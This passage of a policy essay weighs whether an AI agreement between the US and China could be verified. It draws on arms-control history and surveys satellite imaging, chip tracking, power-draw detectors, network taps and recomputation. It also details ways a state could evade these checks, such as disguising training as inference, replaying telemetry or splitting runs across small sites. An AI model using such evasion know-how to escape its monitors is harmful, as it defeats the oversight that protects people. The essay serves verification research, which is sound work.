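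The Biological Weapons Convention fits the rest of the argument badly. The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale for years but gained no decisive advantage, because the United States could have answered a biological attack with nuclear weapons. The United States also lost little by complying, since President Nixon had already given up biological weapons in 1969. And although the convention may have made some Western officials less watchful, the US still publicly questioned the Soviet account of Sverdlovsk in 1980.

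So the United States was probably no worse off with the convention than without it, even though its main rival broke it thoroughly. An unverified AI deal could turn out much worse if a secret lead were decisive. Premise 1 is therefore the most important part of the argument, and we can't learn from the convention whether that premise is true of AI.

### Restraint that serves a state's own interest

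Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 without asking anything of the Soviet Union in return. His advisers thought that the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, and that American research might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The US did not need to check on Moscow, because giving up the weapons made sense whatever Moscow did.

A government could also limit its AI work because it fears losing control of its own systems, which counts against premise 3, that a rival would cheat. Even Aschenbrenner, who thinks a treaty is hopeless, expected that the US might need to delay for about six months at a critical point to make its systems safe.

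Fear of advanced AI can motivate restraint only in governments that feel it, and even then competition weakens the motive. Anthropic wrote in June that one laboratory could pause right away, but that this would accomplish much less than a joint pause and would mainly change who was in front. If a company that worries this much about AI won't stop alone, a government that worries less probably won't either.

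Self-interest is more likely to produce small steps than a long halt to frontier training. A government might test its systems for longer, guard them better against theft, or shut down one that misbehaved, whether or not its rival did the same. A long halt is a much bigger sacrifice, and a government considering one would still worry that its rival might cheat.

### The nuclear reductions of 1991

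On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts in tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons meant for battlefields and naval combat. The United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land-based missiles, and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps on October 5, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin added to them the following January. The two sides made these commitments without signing a treaty or gaining the right to inspect each other.

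Both sides then did much of what they had promised. By the middle of 1992, the US had finished withdrawing its weapons, and Moscow had brought the tactical warheads stationed in other Soviet republics back to Russia. This too counts against premise 3, since a rival mostly complied when it could easily have cheated.

Both governments had strong reasons of their own to act, because the Soviet Union was falling apart and neither wanted thousands of small, portable warheads scattered across it. Bush chose parallel announcements partly because a treaty would have taken too long to negotiate. A shared scare over AI might similarly lead to quick mutual steps before anyone had worked out how to verify them.

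Doubts persist about whether Russia did its part. Russia later reported that it had cut its tactical arsenal by about three quarters, but outsiders couldn't confirm this, partly because they had never known the starting number. Western estimates for 1991 range from roughly 12,000 warheads to more than 20,000, so a cut of three quarters could have left anywhere from about 3,000 to more than 5,000. In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, a US assistant secretary of state, said there was considerable concern that Russia hadn't met all its commitments. Western analysts now estimate that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads, compared with about 200 for the United States.

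That imbalance somewhat supports the claim that unverified deals constrain open societies more. It has been tolerable because each country kept thousands of long-range warheads, so a few hundred hidden tactical ones couldn't decide a war. Aschenbrenner distinguished stable from unstable arms control on the same basis. The 1991 reductions show that rivals sometimes keep unverified promises, but they provide little evidence about promises where a small violation could be decisive.

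### What a weak deal can still do

A deal without inspectors can still give governments a standard to appeal to. Before the Biological Weapons Convention, the main international rule was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of biological weapons but not their possession. The secret Soviet program would have broken no treaty if the convention hadn't also banned possession, and that ban gave the US a legal basis for demanding an explanation of the Sverdlovsk deaths.

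The convention did little to help Britain and the United States discover the Soviet violation, but it helped them follow up after Pasechnik defected. They pressed Gorbachev in private, and their experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. In September 1992 the two governments and Russia agreed on further visits, but these stopped within a few years. Western experts never got into the main Russian military laboratories.

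This reply disputes premise 4, that the honest side would become less vigilant, and the conclusion that a weak deal is worse than none. A government that signs a deal can keep spying on the other side while also gaining regular contacts, agreed definitions and a formal way to complain. In AI, shared testing rules like those the 17 senators proposed could provide some of this without requiring either country to give up its lead.

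The danger is greater if a deal requires substantial sacrifices up front. A government that has stopped its largest training runs loses ground every month that its rival secretly continues, even if it has good channels for complaint. Governments may also face political pressure to ignore early warnings, because officials who negotiated a deal rarely want to announce that it has failed.

### Would a secret lead be decisive?

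Bauschard challenges premise 1 by asking what a country would lead in, by how much, and for how long. A better model doesn't win a war by itself, since a country still has to build drones, supply minerals and electricity, and train troops. China might lead in robotics while the US led in military software. A lead becomes dangerous when it gives one side a specific ability that the other can't counter, such as disabling the other side's weapons through cyberattacks.

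The size of the lead also matters. According to Anthropic's June text, the length of tasks AI models can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, a two-month lead means tasks about 1.4 times as long, a one-year lead 8 times, and a two-year lead 64 times. It is hard to see how a two-month lead would let one great power dominate another, but a two-year lead might.

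A small lead could also grow, which is the best argument for taking premise 1 seriously. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as speedups of real training runs. Still, if AI does more and more of the research, the country with the better system may extend its lead faster, and a violation that looked minor at first could become impossible to reverse.

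Even if unverifiable agreements are worthless, racing has its own dangers, so having no deal isn't a safe baseline. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, a research group, that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed US companies were close to a lasting advantage. He also points out that Amodei fears advanced AI could escape human control, yet assumes when discussing China that the technology would remain a weapon controlled by the state that built it.

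None of these replies addresses premise 2. But if AI work is easy to hide, advocates of racing have a problem too. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once an American victory was clear, and Amodei would slow down only by the length of the American lead. Both plans require a good idea of how far along China is, and if China could hide a forbidden training run, it could also hide a permitted one. Anthropic estimates that US models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones, but admits that such estimates are uncertain. The proposal to deter a dangerous AI project by threatening to sabotage it has the same problem, as the title of AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* suggests, because a state can't sabotage a project it hasn't found.

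## What a state can see of a rival's AI work without permission

National technical means are the satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools that a state uses without the other side's permission. Cold War missile limits relied heavily on them. Most of what governments learn about AI this way is secret, but private analysts now do similar work with commercial satellite images, company filings and trade records. An intelligence agency can presumably do at least as well, so their published estimates are a rough minimum for what a government knows.

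### Satellite images and the Horinger example

Nearly all the electricity that AI chips use turns into heat, which a data center has to remove. The cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI used the visible cooling equipment to estimate how much compute Huawei has at its campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, probably one of the largest AI sites in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains the reasoning, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* adds dates and figures for each building.

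| Step | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power the buildings could support | Type, size and number of cooling units in satellite images | 286 MW in four buildings |
| Buildings in operation | Moving fans, water vapor, parked cars | Three of the four |
| Power in use | Reported share of racks occupied in the district, about 76% | 170 MW |
| Number of chips | Estimated Huawei chip sales, with a four-month lag to installation | About 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B |
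| Computing power | Huawei's published chip performance | 81,000 H100 equivalents |

An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger.

Only the first two steps rely mainly on images. Satellite images can't show which chips are inside, so the last steps depend on sales estimates and company statements. If the racks were full, the site would have about a third more compute. Cottier and Bye give a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents.

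The images were more useful for working out which buildings might hold powerful AI chips. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, but one zone has far fewer cooling towers. Modern AI servers use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, and so need more cooling. Cottier and Bye therefore concluded that this zone probably held no powerful AI chips.

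Horinger is big enough for a very large training run. Its chips have a combined top speed of about $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ operations per second (counting 8-bit operations, a low-precision kind). If they all worked on one run at 40% of that speed for 100 days, they would perform

$$1.6 \times 10^{20} \times 0.4 \times 8.64 \times 10^{6} \approx 5.5 \times 10^{26}$$

operations. The site's servers draw about as much power as 140,000 American homes, but they don't need much room. If each rack draws 40 kW and takes up 3 square meters with its share of the aisles (both rough assumptions), the servers fit into about 13,000 square meters, less than two soccer fields. Many warehouses are larger. The power supply and cooling are what make such a site conspicuous.

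Data centers also take time to build. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes faster construction at a campus planned for 800 MW, where builders finished the first 120 MW within a year. A rival watching by satellite might therefore get one to two years' warning of a new site, which compares well with the 12 months the leader had in Gan's main example. But a cheater could avoid giving this warning by using an existing data center.

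Horinger was also an easy case, because nobody was trying to hide it. Construction began with an official ceremony, and the local government announced that a later building had passed its completion checks. Infrared images can help show whether equipment is running, but they are generally less detailed than ordinary photographs, and analysts still have to know where to look.

Even openly discussed sites can be hard to verify. Cottier and Bye searched widely and found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. In July, however, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) described a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a 1-gigawatt site using only Chinese chips and had switched on part of it. At Horinger's ratio of compute to power, a full gigawatt would support about 480,000 H100 equivalents, nearly six times Horinger's compute. The two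 accounts are consistent if only a small part of the site is running. Otherwise, the report is exaggerated or the search missed something.

Published estimates of China's total data center capacity vary even more, by a factor of 15, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). The paper's own count, from more than 1,000 facilities, is over 24 GW for data centers of all kinds, compared with 56 GW in the United States.

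### Electricity use

A state can use power lines, substations and utility records to estimate the maximum number of chips a rival's site can run. Horinger uses about 1.5 kW per chip, so an unexplained 15 MW of demand could mean 10,000 similar chips. Planning documents may reveal a big new connection years ahead. Live consumption data would show changes within hours, but a foreign government would usually need a hacker or an insider to get it. The method works poorly where a site generates its own power or shares a connection with heavy industry.

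Power use might also hint at what the chips are doing, because the thousands of chips in a training run tend to work and wait in step, so their power demand rises and falls together. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that telling workloads apart this way is probably difficult when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive the observer. It would be harder still from outside the site, since the signal there combines the power use of everything on it.

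### Chip production and trade

A state could instead estimate how many AI chips are being produced. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and their output depends on machines and memory that other companies sell. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia this year. A state can use production estimates like these to work out the maximum size of a secret project, even if it doesn't know where the project is.

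Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centers, partly because several sites can work together on one model. The Horinger figures support this recommendation, since one of the largest sites in the country had taken only about 11% of Huawei's 910C chips by August. Finding the biggest sites would therefore still leave most of the chips unaccounted for.

Smuggling makes the count much less reliable. The US has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates in two ways how many reached China anyway. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents had gone missing or been diverted by the end of 2025, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by how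 much each sells. The median estimates are about 530,000 and 700,000 respectively.

Together, they give a median estimate of 660,000, about a third of China's compute, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mostly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that between 10% and 80% of smuggling had been detected, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the 300,000 were all real, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of 375,000, and a rate of 10% would imply 3 million.

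Other estimates are broadly similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) put the number for 2024 alone at around 140,000 chips. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100 equivalents through 2025. But the agreement is only weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS model.

The gaps can be large. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud provider, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000 have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, more than Horinger's estimated total. It isn't clear how many of the missing chips, if any, reached China.

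Public records alone reveal very little. The research organization C4ADS (2026) found 56 restricted chips in half a year of Chinese procurement documents, and says its findings almost certainly understate the problem. Such records can identify buyers, but they often become public late. In the largest known case, involving $2.5 billion of servers from the US manufacturer Supermicro, the Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments long before prosecutors made the allegations public.

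Chinese companies can also rent chips that never enter China. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US government began mapping these rentals in August, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to them. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Nobody outside the cloud companies seems to have a reliable figure for the rented part, but the US and its partners could close this gap without China's permission by requiring those companies to report who their customers are.

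### Whistleblowers, spies and intercepted messages

People can reveal things that satellites can't, such as the purpose of a project or the existence of a second set of records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblower programs and national intelligence among six possible layers of verification, each of which might detect violations largely on its own, and treats satellite images only as a supplement. Whistleblower programs need no new technology, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

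Suppose $n$ people know about a secret project and each has a chance $p$ of exposing it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each person on a secret project has an independent chance $p$ = 0.5% of exposing it in a given year, a 200-person project has a 63% chance of exposure that year, and a 1,000-person project has a chance of over 99%. The Soviet biological weapons program suggests that $p$ is much lower. If 30,000 people worked on it for the 14 years between the Biological Weapons Convention taking effect and Pasechnik's defection, there was one defection that exposed it in 420,000 person-years. At that rate, a 200-person project would have only a 0.05% chance of exposure in a year.

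This is probably too pessimistic for AI. Many Soviet workers saw only a small part of the program, and few could leave the country, while AI researchers often change employers and some work abroad. But a government running a secret project would choose people it trusted and watch them closely. The real value of $p$ could be almost anywhere between these figures.

Leaks can be very specific. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* analyzes leaked remarks by Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, about the company's computing infrastructure, how it trains its models and how well Huawei's systems work. Analysts still had to compare his claims with technical papers and supply-chain data, because a speaker may exaggerate and a leaker may have ulterior motives.

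Intercepted messages and stolen files can be as specific and arrive faster, sometimes before a training run starts. They could include a run's schedule, its size or an order to keep it out of official records. Encryption and isolated networks can block this source, and a rival that suspects it is being monitored can plant false messages. A government that reveals its evidence may also lose its access, so it might know about a violation but be reluctant to accuse the rival publicly.

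### Published papers and released models

Outsiders can test a model within hours of its release. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), they can also measure its size and estimate the compute behind it. A common rule of thumb is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights the model uses for each word fragment and $D$ is the number of fragments it trained on. A model with 50 billion active weights and 30 trillion fragments would have taken about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The weights reveal $N$, but usually only the developer knows $D$. The rule can also miss later training in which the model practices tasks and learns from the results.

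A release shows only the minimum a developer can do, because the developer may have a better model in private. A state that had secretly broken a cap would have strong reason not to publish the result. Releases are therefore useful for estimating how far along a rival is in an open race, but poor for detecting secret violations of a cap.

### What stays out of sight

A better training method has no heat signature, and a few people can develop it on a modest number of chips. If the method halves the computing operations needed for a given ability, a secret site can be half as big.

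The purpose of a visible data center is nearly as hard to see. Huawei, for example, designed the servers at Horinger both for training large models and for running finished ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to estimate the country's compute from demand. About 32% of the estimated total went to the uses that were hardest to estimate: surveillance, military-related work, recommendation systems and unknown uses.

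A developer can also spread a run across many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips might carry out a large run together, which would force inspectors to watch even fairly small data centers. At Horinger's power use per chip, 5,000 chips need about 7.5 MW. The facilities in Everlyn and colleagues' count average up to about 24 MW each, so a 7.5 MW site would not stand out. The sites would have to exchange a lot of data, which would slow the run and give eavesdroppers another chance to detect it.

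### Estimates of how much compute could be hidden

The most detailed public estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI together. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project expects the two countries to locate 98.5% of existing chips. It assumes that China hides the remaining 1.5% and uses those chips to train the most dangerous military AI it can. A hidden project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

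These numbers assume that the two governments cooperate by tracing chips through the sales records of Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC, sending auditors into each other's chip factories, and moving nearly all chips to sites that the other side can inspect. The US could do much less alone. The 90% range for smuggled chips is 1.3 million H100 equivalents wide, about 16 times the computing power at Horinger.

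The estimate of more than a decade rests mainly on the gap in compute. In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents when the world has around 200 million. That is a tiny share, but still about six times what Horinger has now. The open projects also keep improving, so the level the hidden project must reach keeps rising. Under a complete halt, it would only have to pass a fixed level and might get there much sooner.

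The team thinks a project this large would very likely be discovered by 2040 even without new detection technology, though it is less confident in this forecast than in the one that assumes such technology. That could be too late if the violator can benefit within a year or two. Detection rates for smuggling measure the share of smuggled chips that eventually surfaced, so they don't give the chance of finding one particular project in time. No published figure for that chance seems reliable enough to use in the formulas for $d$.

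### What each side can see of the other

The US has an unusual advantage because an American company designed many of the chips China uses. That advantage shrinks as Chinese developers switch to Huawei, since Nvidia's sales records don't cover chips made in China. Chinese companies also disclose less. Everlyn and colleagues note that the biggest tenant of Chinese data centers files no annual report with US regulators and that several of the largest landlords have never listed their shares.

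China can also learn a lot about American data centers from company accounts, planning hearings and the local press. In 2025, TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described a study that found weaknesses throughout the American industry, which buys generators, transformers and other critical parts from China. US officials also suspect a Megaspeed executive of spying for China, according to Grunewald. American agencies surely spy on Chinese laboratories too, but there is little public evidence of how well they do.

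The two countries would also be looking for different things. China has relatively little compute, so the US would worry mostly about chips it hadn't counted and sites it hadn't found. An American violation, however, could take place in a building China already knows about. A secret run that needed as much compute as all of Horinger provides would use only about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, and satellite images would show the same cooling towers as before.

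## What inspectors, records and chip-level checks could add

A state that consents to checks can show its rival things that satellites can't, such as how many chips a building holds and what they have been computing. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to carry out undeclared training runs of more than $10^{26}$ operations. (US companies had to report runs above that size from October 2023 until January 2025.) At the chip speeds assumed earlier, a run of that size would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days, or about 8,000 chips for a year.

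To check the rule, each side would declare its AI chips, and inspectors would count them and confirm where they are. Instruments would record what the chips do. Inspectors would then recompute a sample of the records in a facility that both sides trust, and ask for further access wherever they found a discrepancy. A gap in one step can make the others ineffective.

### Counting the chips and locating them

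Inspectors could visit each declared data center, count the chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published Scher and Thiergart's report on verification, judges in its March 2026 *Summary* of the report that such visits could start almost immediately with current technology. A count proves that the listed chips are where the list puts them, but not that the list includes every chip.

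To detect undeclared chips, inspectors would have to compare the declared total with the number of chips ever made. New chips are fairly easy to follow. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Older chips are harder to follow. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it identified the buildings for only about 15% of the total. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so two governments that opened their sales records to each other would do better.

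To rule out a forbidden run, inspectors, records and chip-level checks would need to account for nearly all of the world's chips. If all chips were equally fast, the 29,000 needed for such a run would be about one in 700 of the total. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, cooperating governments locate 98.5% of existing chips. That would leave about 300,000 missing, enough for ten forbidden runs at once if one party held them all. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that if the parties kept lowering the cap as training methods improved, the search for hidden capacity would be the first check to fail. Satellites reliably pick out sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Monitoring of declared chips holds up better under a lower cap, because it works chip by chip.

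Between visits, a chip could confirm its location by answering timed signals from several servers. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, so a chip with a 5-millisecond round trip is at most 500 km from the server. The operator could make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but not nearer. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key, making it a simple attestation (a tamper-evident report from the hardware). MIRI warns that current chips don't stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key and sending replies from another device. For now, timed signals could make visits less frequent but couldn't replace them.

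### Recording what the chips do

Even after inspectors have counted an operator's chips, the operator can use them in a secret run. Operators could keep logs of every job, but a cheating operator would falsify them, so inspectors need evidence that is harder to fake.

One source of evidence is the standard readings that chips report about themselves. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine of them, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second on nine models of Nvidia chip. Over 1,404 runs, their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they then devised ways to disguise training and improved the detector. It averaged 92% accuracy against a type of disguise it had never seen, but fell to 43% in the worst case. The readings also pass through software that the operator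 controls, so a state could replay a recording of innocent work. The method needs tamper-proof readings, which today's chips don't provide.

An inspector could avoid that problem by clamping a separate sensor around the power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) did this with one Nvidia H200 chip in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recording 17 language models and 25 other workloads in five-second samples. Their detector separated training, inference (running a finished model) and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen. Training is recognizable mainly by a brief dip in power when the chip updates the model's weights.

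They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. The most effective one updated only a small part of the model and surrounded each update with real inference. The detector caught it between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98% of the time with an added rule to detect the dip. The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so a cheater would need roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips or as much time, which makes the run easier to detect by other means.

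In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) took the opposite approach on the same type of chip. The detector was trained only on the declared work and flagged everything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. In one day of testing, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden in declared inference, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

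The weak point is the initial recording of permitted work. When Kimpson included training in about 5% of the samples used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed the best-hidden training completely and raised no alarm to reveal the problem. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the operator make the recording, and later run some training of their own to see whether the detector reacts. Scale is another problem, because the test used only one chip and a tiny model. It produced one false alarm, which is too few to give a reliable rate, but at that rate 100,000 chips would set off about 270,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips.

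Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, explain that the same energy can pay for a few expensive operations or many cheap ones. An operator can do the declared work cheaply and spend the energy it saves on hidden work. As a share of what the machine could do in the period, the hidden work that fits within the energy budget is at most

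$$h\,\frac{r_{\text{hi}}-r_{\text{lo}}}{r_{\text{cov}}}+\frac{\Delta E_0}{r_{\text{cov}}\,C_{\max}}$$

Here $h$ is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, $r_{\text{hi}}$ and $r_{\text{lo}}$ are the most and least energy that a declared operation could plausibly use, and $r_{\text{cov}}$ is the least energy that a hidden operation could use. $\Delta E_0$ is the uncertainty about the energy used for everything else, and $C_{\max}$ is the machine's capacity in operations. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

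On Nvidia A100 chips, a power meter alone couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster, less precise number format. The 116% is a cautious upper limit, but one cheating schedule hid at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% under the tightest restrictions, which included letting the verifier re-run the declared work. If these percentages also applied to Huawei's chips, 5.9% of Horinger's top speed over 100 days would be about $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, just under the example cap, and 41% would be more than five times the cap.

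In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), the same three researchers look for the regular rhythm of training in the power draw of a whole data center, which would take far fewer sensors. So far they have tested this only in simulation.

### Tapping the network

Inspectors could also record the data that enters and leaves a site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every cable between a data center and the outside world and compute hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal the data itself. The rival receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Months later, the rival can pick some hashes and demand the matching data, so the operator can't rewrite its records in the meantime.

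Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. A passive glass splitter copies the outgoing hashes to the operator, who can check that nothing else is leaving. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

A tap at the edge of a site makes it hard to get the results of a training run out unnoticed, though it can't detect the run itself. In the working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), Cankaya considers it realistic to keep secret leaks below a few kilobits per second, but not to stop them entirely. At one kilobit per second, a model with a trillion 8-bit weights would take about 250 years to leak. But that rate also allows about 11 megabytes a day, the text of about ten long novels, so a cheater could run the forbidden model inside the site and send out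 its answers.

### Recomputing a sample

Suppose an operator spends the summer training a model on 29,000 chips but records them as answering customers' questions. A trusted machine can take a recorded question, run the recorded model on it and compare the result with the recorded answer. The operator could only produce records that pass this test by doing the inference, which would use up the computing time it wanted for the secret run. So if the records are accurate and account for everything the chips could have done, the chips had no capacity left for a large hidden run. An operator could instead record the chips as idle, and inspectors would need the power sensors to catch that.

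Inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the recorded work. The earlier formula for leaks from a secret project, $1-(1-p)^n$, also gives the chance of catching at least one false record, where $p$ is the share of records that are false and $n$ is the number of random checks. At a site with 200,000 chips, the example run would take up about 14% of capacity. If each record covers the same amount of computing, 20 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing it. With 3,000 checks, inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting falsification even if only 0.1% of records were false. That share equals the work of 200 chips, which over 100 days is less than 1% of the cap. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the site, so sampling is one of the easier parts of the verification chain, provided the records cover every chip.

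The comparison is hard because computers round their results, and the order of additions affects the rounding. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But 4 + 4 is 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. AI chips do billions of such sums in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests they are handling at once. One solution, proposed in *DiFR* (2025), is to accept differences no larger than rounding would explain. However, any tolerance lets a cheater hide some information.

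Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that the tolerance may be unnecessary for inference. Repeated runs matched bit for bit when the hardware model, software, weights, division of work and batch size (the number of requests in each batch) stayed the same, except in a few routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the operator has to log just one extra number per step. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced every bit of a small language model's results from several generations of Nvidia chip, so a verifier doesn't need to own the same hardware.

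Training is harder to check than inference, partly because each step depends on all the earlier ones and the chips exchange far more data. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until checks on training are ready. Until then, because the example rule allows any run that a state declares, a state could declare a modest run and carry out a much bigger one instead.

The recomputation has to happen somewhere that exposes neither side's secrets. Cankaya's system overview proposes a sealed room inside the operator's own data center with at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. Each cluster repeats the same work, and a verdict leaves the room only if the clusters agree. A fast chip that nobody trusts can do the heavy calculation as long as it has no access to the expected answer.

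Cryptography could eventually make the room unnecessary. As Lawfare explains, one party can run agreed code on private data and prove to another that the result is valid without revealing the data. One such system took 803 seconds on a single A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 word fragments. Ten A100s could produce about 1,100 of these proofs a day, enough to show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.28% of that day's work was false. But larger models take more computation to prove, and current proofs don't reproduce the chips' exact rounding.

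### When the numbers don't fit

A mismatch shows only that something differs from the declaration. The operator may have logged the wrong software version, a chip may have made an error, or someone may be cheating. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't by itself establish a violation. Inspectors might first ask for more records, then ask to visit the machines involved.

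If the missing chips might be at an undeclared site, records from declared sites won't help, and inspectors need to enter the suspected building. Six of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares include such challenge inspections. An inspection can show that a warehouse holds no hidden chips, but not that inspectors chose the right warehouse. A host might also refuse entry. Baker and colleagues point out that a deal could make refusal itself a violation, which would allow a response without proof of a secret run.

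### How the main designs differ

Baker and colleagues, writing for the research organization RAND in July 2025, rely on overlap among their six layers:

- security features inside the chips
- network taps
- sensors such as power meters, combined with recomputation
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Features inside the chip could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but taps and sensors are better suited to chips already in use. The last three methods could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the first three until research advances substantially.

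In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report from the same month, Harack, Trager and colleagues examine what verification would work under difficult conditions. They assume that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might cover that work too. Their main scheme would put single-purpose verification hardware in data centers and send evidence to a separate data center that all parties had verified. They conclude that states couldn't verify rules on data center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even then.

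MIRI starts with three goals: tracking chips, checking that nobody is using them for large-scale training, and certifying tests of finished models. Its estimate of how soon verification could start is more optimistic than the Oxford report's, but the two are compatible because inspectors could count chips right away, even if proof of what the chips computed would take years.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these designs, is by a team of Chinese and Western researchers. They discuss how to turn broad safety goals into specific claims that someone can check, and describe three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. In the chain above, visits by inspectors would presumably count as oversight, recomputation as proof, and built-in taps or sensors as infrastructure. The researchers stress that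 the methods vary in maturity and need testing with the authorities and industry. The paper doesn't commit either government to anything, but it shows that researchers from both countries can agree on a list of options.

### Using guards where the technology isn't ready

Much of the unfinished technology is meant to protect equipment that nobody is watching. A chip that reports its own work must resist tampering by a government that has it in a laboratory for months. Cankaya notes that researchers have hidden sabotage in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that even an electron microscope can barely detect. The system overview therefore assumes that rival states will never fully trust each other's processors, and uses guards, cameras and surprise inspections to stop anyone from rewiring the taps.

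Inspectors can also stand in for technical checks at other steps of verification. They can count chips that don't yet support location checks, and watch an operator record its normal workload. If doubts remain about some chips, inspectors can have the host cut the power and then check that it stays off. *How to Catch a GPU* treats a complete shutdown as the fallback when every other check is inconclusive, because it works even if nobody can tell what the chips were doing.

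Guarding the chips would require many guards across many buildings and leave the host much more exposed. Moving the chips into fewer, larger sites would reduce the number of guards needed.

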